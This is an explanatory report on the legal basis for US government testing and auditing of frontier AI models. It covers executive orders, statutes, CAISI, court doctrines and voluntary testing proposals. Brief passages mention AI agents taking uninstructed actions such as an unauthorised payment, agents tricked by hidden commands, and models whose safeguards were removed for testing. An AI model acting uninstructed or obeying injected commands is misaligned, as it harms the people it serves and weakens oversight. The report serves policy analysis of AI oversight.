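# Executive orders or statute: the legal basis for frontier AI testing and government audits in the United States

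## Who can require an AI developer to be tested

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most of the leading models, and the federal government tests some of them before their public release. It looks for abilities that could do serious harm if misused, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers take part by agreement. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring companies to submit models for testing before release or to admit outside auditors.

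Testing became urgent for the White House in April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in software. Until then, the Trump administration had wanted as little AI regulation as possible. Anthropic's announcement alarmed some federal officials, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, an NPR report. In June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their strongest models for review. Whether anyone in government can require a review depends on the legal instrument they use.

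### Statutes, orders, regulations and agreements

A bill becomes a statute when both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each house vote to override a veto. A statute can bind companies, private citizens and the government's own agencies. It stays in force until Congress repeals it, unless it has an expiry date or a court finds it unconstitutional. The federal computer fraud statutes, for example, apply to a person who uses an AI agent to break into a bank's network, even though Congress wrote them long before such agents existed.

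An executive order is a written direction to federal agencies that the president alone issues. It applies to private companies only through powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives. The same president or the next one can revoke it with a signature. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it just under fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

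A smaller order shows the limits of such a direction. On 29 September 2026 Trump told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, covers only the executive branch's non-statutory documents, because a president cannot amend a statute. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, directed his state's agencies to keep the old term, and that Representative Ted Lieu predicted Congress would keep it too. Trump called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy, but the order does not require any of them to stop.

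An agency can make regulations only where a statute gives it the authority to do so. The usual process, called rulemaking, begins with a published draft and a period for public comment. The final regulation binds companies much as a statute does, within the limits set by the statute that authorized it. To undo the regulation, the agency normally has to go through rulemaking again, though Congress can override it and a court can strike it down if the agency exceeded its authority or skipped a required step. On 16 November 2026, for instance, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule, which usually takes effect before the agency has finished considering comments. The rule dealt with a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

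A voluntary agreement binds only the parties that sign it, and in practice often only for as long as they want it to. The accord that Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary and puts no new legal duty on the signatories. Trump called it "morally binding", according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

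Trump's testing order of June 2026, Executive Order 14409, requires several agencies to design, within 60 days, a framework for reviewing models, but developers can choose whether to participate. The order's closing provisions also limit the agencies to existing law and the money Congress has appropriated (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

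### The government's testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for most of the government's unclassified AI testing. It is an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, which is part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced its conversion into CAISI on 3 June 2025. The office changed its name again after the order of September 2026, and NIST's official web page for it is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Most writing about the office still uses the name CAISI.

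CAISI has worked by agreement with developers under all three of its names. Its current mandate is to make voluntary agreements with them, to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, giving priority to cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to help industry write voluntary standards. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. If a test goes badly, CAISI can tell the developer and the rest of the government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July 2026 that neither has a legal duty to act on what it reports.

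FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported in June 2026 that CAISI lacked formal authorisation from Congress. Lawmakers had appropriated up to $10 million for it for the 2026 fiscal year, but an appropriation only supplies money for a year, while a statute that authorises an office can fix its duties until Congress changes them. Without such a statute, the executive branch has been free to direct the centre as it chooses. Transformer reported that the White House removed a new head of CAISI four days into his tenure in April 2026, and that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models in June. NIST has since posted at least one, on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June.

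Members of both parties want to make the centre permanent. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued at a hearing that it is unhealthy for each new administration to start an agency afresh, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. His bill, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, passed the House science committee unanimously on 25 June 2026. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, which Obernolte himself called insufficient, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In the Senate, Todd Young and Maria Cantwell had reintroduced a bill with a similar purpose in February. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Either would make the centre harder to abolish, but a president could still shape its work by choosing who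 runs it, unless Congress wrote protections against that.

### Four things that go by the name of testing

Testing, in the strict sense, means examining a model, so the tester needs access to it. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, without the developer's help because DeepSeek had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, for anyone to download. American developers mostly keep their best models' weights private. Pre-deployment testing, which takes place before release, therefore needs either the developer's consent or a law that requires the developer to allow it.

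In an audit, an outside auditor checks whether a developer's practices, safeguards and claims meet a stated standard. The audit may cover how the company tests its models, who has access to them and what information reaches the board. It is meant to catch a company that guards a model badly even if the model passes every test. The signatories of the September accord promised to hire an independent external auditor to judge whether their internal controls work. This month the White House announced a deadline of 31 December 2026 for doing so, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, which draws on Reuters.

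On 16 October 2026, NIST and two security agencies published practices for developers to voluntarily report AI incidents and near misses to the renamed CAISI and the National Security Agency, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. For example, a developer might report that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, made a payment nobody told it to make. The agencies counted only "uninstructed" actions as the cause of a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that if an outsider tricks the agent with hidden commands, its actions count as instructed, although the damage might be the same and other reporting rules could still apply.

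Licensing gives the government a veto. American chip makers, for example, may not ship certain advanced chips to China until the Commerce Department approves the sale. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 for Chinese buyers, according to records cited by Lau and colleagues. Under a similar licence for AI models, a developer could not release a model until the government approved it. Executive Order 14409 expressly authorises no such requirement, so a developer that lends a model for review may release it whatever the reviewers think. But the government has other powers it could use, as CIO Dive pointed out. Some bills in Congress would license auditors, which can be confused with licensing models but is much milder, since a licensed auditor need not have any power to block a release.

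### Timeline, October 2023 to November 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes it on his first day back in office.
- 3 June 2025: The Commerce Department announces that the US AI Safety Institute will become CAISI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary review of some models before release.
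- June 2026: The Commerce Department places export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic suspends access.
- Second half of 2026: The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill for outside audits of AI developers, is before the House.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the voluntary accord.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress.

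Any federal testing statute before 2029 will probably need Trump's signature. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, in the Congress that sits from January 2027. They also cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats can pass a bill in the House with their own votes, but ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

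### Two separate questions

The dispute is about whether testing should be based on executive action or a statute, and whether outside audits of AI companies should be compulsory. The proposals in Washington do not fit the common assumption that a statute would make audits compulsory and executive action would leave them voluntary.

H.R. 9363 would establish CAISI in law but keep testing voluntary and give the centre no power to regulate developers, according to a summary by Modern Action, a civic information site. Opponents of mandates can therefore support such a law. Michael Kratsios, who directs science policy at the White House, told Congress in January 2026 that putting CAISI into law was an important part of the administration's agenda, and he wanted the centre to concentrate on standards. By contrast, the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan,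 a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June, would require frontier developers to engage a licensed auditor, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

The accord combines executive action with voluntary audits, though it adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. The executive branch can also compel developers without a new statute. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department also relied on existing powers when it acted against Anthropic in June 2026. Someone who wants compulsory audits soon, and doubts that Congress and the president will agree on a bill, might therefore start by looking for an existing statute that lets an agency order them.

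## What executive orders can and cannot do

A president who wants compulsory testing needs an existing statute, because the Constitution alone gives the office little power over private companies at home. The leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, arose from a steel industry labour dispute in 1952, during the Korean War.

### The steel seizure and Jackson's three categories

The steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for 9 April 1952. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the war effort, since nearly all weapons contain steel. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, he issued Executive Order 10340, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. In June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three.

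Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court, reprinted by FindLaw, starts from the rule that the power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". Black found no such power in either. Two statutes let the government take private property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions. It called the procedure in one of the statutes, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants in labour emergencies. Black also rejected Truman's command of the armed forces as a basis for the order, because he considered preventing strikes a job for lawmakers.

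Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, which argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the same subject. Jackson sorted cases into three categories, though he admitted that the scheme was somewhat over-simplified. The scheme would apply, for example, to a presidential order requiring every developer of a frontier model to give the model to CAISI before release and wait until the testers have finished.

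If Congress has authorised the order, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest. Courts would read the authority generously, and a developer who sued would carry a heavy burden. The developer would have to rely mainly on limits that also bind Congress, such as freedom of speech. But Congress has passed no law on testing frontier models, so the president would have to show that an older statute authorises the order. Most of the argument in court would then be about what that statute means.

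Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president can rely only on the powers of the office. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which Congress's inaction may sometimes invite a president to act, and he expected such cases to depend more on events than on theory. A government lawyer would probably try to place the testing order in this zone by describing what a model could do to military networks. But silence from Congress does not give the president a power the office lacks. As commander in chief, a president can surely order the armed forces to test any model they use. Telling a company in San Francisco when it may sell software to the public is much harder to justify under that power. Jackson was willing to read the military power broadly when it was used against the outside world, but not when a president turned it on an ordinary economic dispute at home.

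A president who acts against the will of Congress has the weakest position and can rely only on powers that Congress cannot restrict. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had laid down three other procedures for such situations and Truman had used none of them. A developer challenging the testing order would look for similar evidence of disapproval, but there is little at present. The defence authorisation act for 2021 required NIST to write a risk-management framework for AI and specified that it be voluntary, but that is far from a ban on compulsory tests. Bills that never reached a vote are even weaker evidence that Congress disapproves.

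H.R. 9363 would put CAISI into law. If the bill provided that companies take part by agreement, a developer could argue against compulsory testing under an executive order on the ground that Congress had considered the matter and chosen consent. Supporters of compulsory testing who see the bill as a harmless first step therefore have reason to look closely at its wording. A sentence preserving any other powers the executive branch has would remove most of the problem.

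### How an order reaches a company

A president can put an agency's existing powers to work on a company in several ways.

A president can direct an agency to write regulations under a statute. Some statutes also let an agency demand information without a full regulation, and Biden's 2023 order used one of them, the Defense Production Act, to obtain safety-test results. In either case, the company's duty comes from the statute. A developer that refuses to report has violated the statute or the agency's demand, and the executive order matters only because it directed the agency to act.

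A president can set conditions on what the government buys. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and to write those standards into contracts. A president could also make pre-deployment testing a condition of sale, and a developer that objected could decline to sell to the government. But there are limits to what a president can require through contracts. In 2021 President Biden relied on a statute about economical and efficient purchasing to require that federal contractors' staff be vaccinated against COVID-19. Three federal appeals courts kept injunctions against that requirement in place for states that had sued. Testing a model that the government is about to buy is much more closely related to the purchase than vaccinating a contractor's staff. A contract term that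 covered all of a company's models, including those no agency wants, would be harder to defend.

Trump's testing order of June 2026, Executive Order 14409, uses two further methods, according to the text on the White House website. It directs the White House budget office to look for grant programmes that could fund AI tools for detecting software vulnerabilities, and it directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Neither step puts a new duty on developers. Grants can influence a university or a small security firm, but a frontier developer can easily do without them, and a change in enforcement priorities does not create a new crime.

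*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, an Institute for Law & AI memo written while Biden's order was still in force, surveyed the legal powers the government might use, deliberately including some far-fetched options. It rated the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, funding conditions and consumer protection law as the most promising. It concluded that existing law could support partial measures but not a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier models. It did not estimate how likely any partial measure was to survive a lawsuit, because too much would depend on how an agency carried it out.

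### What limits the agency

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how most federal agencies make and defend their decisions. It does not apply to the president, so a company that objects to an executive order usually waits for an agency to act on it and then sues the agency. Under the act, a court can set aside a final decision that exceeds the agency's statutory authority, skips a required procedure, or is "arbitrary and capricious". In practice, this last ground means the agency ignored an important part of the problem or failed to give a sensible explanation.

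To require testing by regulation, an agency would have to decide which models to cover, what the tests measure and how long they may take, and respond to significant comments on its draft. Rulemaking often takes more than a year, during which a developer may release several new models. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal risks of restricting dangerous AI, supports government approval of models but considers slow rulemaking one of the largest obstacles to it. To move faster, an agency can skip the comment period if it shows good cause, and the Administrative Procedure Act requires no comment period for rules about grants, contracts, and military or foreign affairs. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the act. An administration in a hurry will therefore be tempted to use contracts and export controls even where an ordinary regulation would work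 better.

Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's view of its own powers. From 1984, courts generally had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The facts of the case resemble the debate over AI audits. A fisheries statute let the government place observers on fishing boats and named three groups that had to pay for them. The agency decided it could charge Atlantic herring boats too, although they were in none of the three groups. The justices left the lower courts to decide whether the fee was legal, without deferring to the agency.

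An agency with a statutory power to collect information from AI developers might similarly conclude that it can make them hire and pay outside auditors. Before 2024, a court might have accepted that interpretation if the statute was vague. Now the agency would have to persuade a judge that its interpretation is the best one. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for example by having it define "frontier model" and update the definition. Courts would then check only that the agency stayed within the bounds Congress set and reasoned properly.

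The major questions doctrine sets a stricter test when an agency or president claims a power of great economic and political importance. Congress must have clearly authorised that power, and a possible reading of vague words is not enough. In 2022 the Supreme Court refused to treat a duty to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" as authority for a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people. The next year it held that a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not let the government cancel $430 billion of loans.

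No fixed sum of money triggers the doctrine, so whether it applies to an AI rule is a matter of judgement. Mark and Scher conclude, partly for this reason, that requiring government approval for models would need new legislation. That seems right for a rule that blocks every frontier release until an official approves it. Requiring a few developers to report the results of tests they have already run is a much smaller use of power, and a court might well decide whether it is lawful from the ordinary meaning of the statute.

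Executive orders are also limited by funding. The Constitution forbids the executive branch to spend money that Congress has not appropriated, so a president cannot enlarge CAISI's budget of up to $10 million by ordering it to do more work. Congress can also forbid spending on a particular order. Six days after Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to bar the use of federal funds to carry it out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). Markey also offered the bill as an amendment to a spending package. This is often the better way to enact such a ban, because a president who vetoes a spending package may shut down part of the government.

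### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

Emergency statutes are the most attractive source of authority for a president who wants to act quickly, because Congress wrote them broadly. The most important one for AI testing and audits is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). To use it, a president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that originates wholly or largely abroad. The president may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit a wide range of transactions, including imports and exports, involving property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest.

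Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in 2025 to impose tariffs, citing drug trafficking and trade deficits as the emergencies. The duties were at least 10 per cent on goods from all trading partners, and at one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

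The majority relied on the text of the act, which lists many powers over foreign commerce but mentions neither tariffs nor duties. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. The act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's interpretation would have made part of the act unconstitutional.

Chief Justice Roberts also applied the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split into three camps. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough. Roberts's discussion of the doctrine is therefore not a holding of the Court, but it shows how the three justices in the middle would approach the next case.

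In that discussion Roberts refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine. He quoted Robert Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that the first emergency declared under IEEPA, over the Iranian hostage crisis, was still in force more than four decades later. Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end an emergency against a president's wishes. Roberts also thought it significant that no president had used the act to impose tariffs in almost fifty years.

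After the ruling, a president would still have a fairly strong legal basis for using IEEPA to stop foreign customers from using a dangerous model, because the act expressly covers prohibiting exports and the justices left that power intact. The act would be a poor basis for requiring every model to be tested before Americans can use it, because the president would have to find a threat from abroad and a foreign interest in each transaction. Government lawyers might point to foreign investors or users, but a challenger would ask for an earlier case in which a president used the act to test domestic products, just as Roberts asked for an earlier tariff under it.

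On the other hand, Roberts gave heavy weight to the fact that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone, and testing is not a tax. He left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that touch foreign affairs. Justice Kavanaugh, in a dissent joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would not have applied it to foreign affairs at all. A testing order that a president tied closely to foreign hackers or spies could therefore win votes that the tariffs did not. The order would still have to fit the words of the act, and the three justices who decided the tariff case on the text alone would presumably hold the government to them.

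### The closing clauses, and how an order ends

Nearly every modern executive order ends with the same few paragraphs, and the main ones match word for word in the December 2025 and June 2026 orders on AI. These paragraphs have legal effects, even though they look like boilerplate.

One clause requires agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". An official who finds that a statute forbids a step in the order must follow the statute, and one who has no money for it must wait for Congress. Government lawyers also cite the clause to argue that an order which requires only lawful action cannot itself be unlawful. Courts have disagreed about this argument. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., relied on such a clause in upholding an order on construction contracts. In 2018 the appeals court in San Francisco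 held that a similar clause did not save an order that told agencies to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officials. Congress had not authorised the withholding, and the judges would not let the clause override the order's plain command.

Another clause preserves the authority that a statute gives a department or its head. For example, if Congress assigned a decision to the Secretary of Commerce, the order does not reassign it to someone else.

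A third clause states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Executive Order 14409 provides for government access to a covered frontier model, one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. If an agency kept its access for 45 days, the developer could not sue for a breach of the order and would need another basis, such as its written agreement with the agency or trade secret law. The clause does not prevent lawsuits under the Constitution or the Administrative Procedure Act.

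The June order includes a disclaimer that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. This may reassure developers, but the disclaimer applies only to that section. The same president could sign a different order the next day, and the disclaimer does not affect any licensing power that an agency holds under a statute.

A new president can end an order by signing another, without giving reasons or inviting public comment, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. Undoing what agencies did under the old order takes longer. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed another that told officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Courts can review those reversals. In 2020 the Supreme Court blocked the first Trump administration from ending a programme that protected immigrants who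 had arrived as children, because the Department of Homeland Security had not properly considered the alternatives. The Court did so even though the programme rested on a departmental memorandum. A president who wants a testing requirement to survive the next election is therefore better off having an agency finish a regulation than relying on the order alone.

### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

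Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after attempts in Congress to pass a moratorium on state AI regulation had failed. The text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), complains of 50 different regulatory systems and singles out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how AI systems treat protected groups. It gave federal officials the following tasks:

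- The attorney general was to set up a task force within 30 days whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Secretary of Commerce was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and to make states with such laws ineligible for certain broadband funds as far as federal law allows.
- Agencies were to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their other discretionary grants.
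- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make developers alter truthful outputs.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would do the same more broadly, while sparing state laws on child safety and a few other subjects.

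A president's statement of policy cannot preempt, or displace, state law. Federal law can, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. An agency's regulation can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency the power to make it. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) was therefore right on the law when it attacked headlines from several news outlets saying Trump had blocked states from regulating AI. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* compares Trump's executive order with airline deregulation and the Clean Air Act, where Congress itself decided to displace state rules. Under the order, the Commerce Department has to identify a state law, the Justice Department has to sue, and a court has to grant an injunction before anything changes for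 a company in that state.

Each of the order's other methods also depends on a statute. The broadband money comes from a $42.5 billion programme that Congress created, and *March 2026*, a legal briefing from Mondaq, estimated that about $21 billion of it was at stake. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said in Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026) that the executive branch has limited freedom to change the terms of such grants by itself. He also doubted that either commission has authority to regulate AI or to preempt the states. The doubt about the FCC matters most for testing, because a national disclosure standard would come closer to a compulsory federal rule for AI models than anything in the June 2026 order. Congress gave the FCC power over communications by wire and radio, and after *Loper Bright* a judge would decide, without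 deferring to the agency, whether that power covers the inner workings of a language model.

The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026. On 24 April, the Justice Department asked to join a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed against Colorado earlier that month over the state's AI law. It was the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In its announcement, the department alleged that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended disparities between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department did not argue that the president's order had overridden the law.

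No judge has ruled on that argument. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended the deadlines in the case at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, who expected the legislature to change the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that companies would not face penalties for anything they did up to two weeks after a future injunction ruling. On 14 May Colorado replaced the statute with a narrower one, which drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and relies mostly on notices, explanations and human review. Its main requirements start on 1 January 2027. In late October the state was still writing the rules and the court's order still barred enforcement, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

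It is hard to say how much the order contributed to the repeal of Colorado's AI law. The law had been in trouble since it passed in 2024, and Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law* attributes the repeal to worries about compliance costs. The threat of a federal lawsuit is unlikely to have helped the law's defenders. The FTC missed its March deadline and then issued only a proposed statement, which would not bind anyone, with comments due by 31 July. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that the proposal targeted the Colorado law after the state had repealed it.

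By June 2026 other states were still passing new AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In September a federal judge refused to suspend a Minnesota law against AI tools that turn pictures of real people into sexual images. xAI had sued by itself, on free speech grounds, and the judge found that the public interest strongly favoured the state.

The White House also tried persuasion in February, when it sent Utah a one-page memo against a bill that would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans, assess risks and report some incidents. The memo called the bill "unfixable" but gave no legal reason why Utah could not pass it. Doug Fiefia, the bill's Republican sponsor, had already responded to the December order by saying he would support a national framework if it came through Congress.

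## The case for voluntary testing run by the executive branch

A president who cannot order developers to submit their models for testing can still ask them to, and several of the largest American developers have agreed. Supporters of voluntary testing want to build on these agreements. Agencies already have the power to test a model that a company shares with them, warn the rest of the government about it, and help hospitals, banks and local authorities prepare. A court is unlikely to stop this work because it doesn't require a new law or a strained reading of an existing one.

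Supporters also value the freedom to change course quickly. Biden's 2023 order identified the most powerful models mainly by the computing power used to train them. By 2026 officials were more worried about models' ability to break into computer systems, and Trump's order could define the models it covered by that ability without waiting for Congress to amend a statute. The voluntary incident practices also came quickly. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and by October developers had ten recommended practices for detecting, containing and reporting them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Rulemaking would probably have taken longer. Developers can ignore the practices, but supporters expect most to follow them, because a company that had refused free federal help would look very bad after a disaster.

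### What developers already give CAISI

CAISI made its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. These agreements and the newer ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI give the centre early access to models. Developers also frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This helps because a publicly available model usually refuses dangerous requests, which hides how much it could help an attacker who got around the refusals. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and some of the work can take place in classified facilities. NIST drafted the agreements to be flexible so that testing can keep up with the models.

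This access is probably the best evidence for the voluntary view. A statute could also require companies to provide models without safeguards, but a company would then have reason to hand over only what the law requires and refer every further request to its lawyers. Testers who need a developer's engineers to explain a strange result are better off when the company is cooperating by choice.

Cooperation has also produced new tests. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. The questions are realistic, and their answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them and found that the models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI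 partnership*.

Companies sometimes volunteer bad news as well. In early December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then publicly backed the government's call to upgrade encryption, according to AP's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). The companies and the government wanted the same thing in that case, but a test result that gave reason to delay a profitable release would strain the voluntary arrangement more.

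### The "kick the tires" proposal

Lawfare, a legal site, published a detailed plan for voluntary testing, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026), on the day CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House was then considering a "review system" for frontier models. Ball and Frazier doubted that the Defense Production Act or any other existing statute could support compulsory vetting. They argued that the president did not need compulsory vetting, because the country's problem was a lack of time to prepare.

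Developers learn what a new model can do weeks or months before the people who have to defend against its misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take humans 20 hours. A small business or a county election office has little chance of preparing for such an attack without warning.

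Under the proposal, a developer whose model had materially new abilities would lend it to CAISI two or three weeks before general release, but the government could not block the release at any point. If the tests showed a threat to critical infrastructure or public bodies, CAISI would immediately tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps civilian agencies and private companies defend their networks. CISA's director would then have to decide whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", a condition in the Homeland Security Act. If so, CISA could use existing emergency money from the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help the organisations at risk by looking for weaknesses, analysing malicious software and protecting networks.

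The legal basis for releasing the money is the weakest part of the proposal. Ball and Frazier think that putting a powerful hacking model on general sale would probably count as a significant incident, since the legal definition includes events likely to harm the economy or public confidence. But the act also requires the incident to be specific and imminent, and a release makes many attacks more likely without making it possible to identify a particular one. A cautious government lawyer might want to wait for the first attack. Congress could remove the doubt with a short amendment, but the proposal was supposed to work without one.

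Ball and Frazier acknowledge that voluntary testing depends on developers agreeing to it, and they offer several reasons why they might. If a company released a model with strong hacking abilities a few days before the November elections, a losing candidate could blame the model for tampering with the count, and the company would struggle to disprove it. The company could cite a recent federal test in its defense. Taking part might also keep Congress from imposing stricter requirements. In return, CISA would have to protect what it learned as carefully as it protects reports of software flaws from independent researchers, or companies would conclude that cooperation leads to leaks.

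The argument from reputation works only if the public can find out which companies let the government test their models. Ball and Frazier assumed that CAISI would rely on publicly disclosed evaluations, but four weeks later the president signed an order that relied on classified ones.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the June order, as printed in the Federal Register, gives the main work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. They must consult others, including the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The section covers only a model's cyber abilities, so testing whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons still depends on CAISI's agreements.

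Under clause (a), the three agencies must develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests for comparing models) and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. "Such a determination" could refer to the choice of threshold, the decision on each model, or both.

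Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order does not define them, but another section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that might receive covered models. Partners could use a model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before criminals had access to anything similar. The order also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing repairs.

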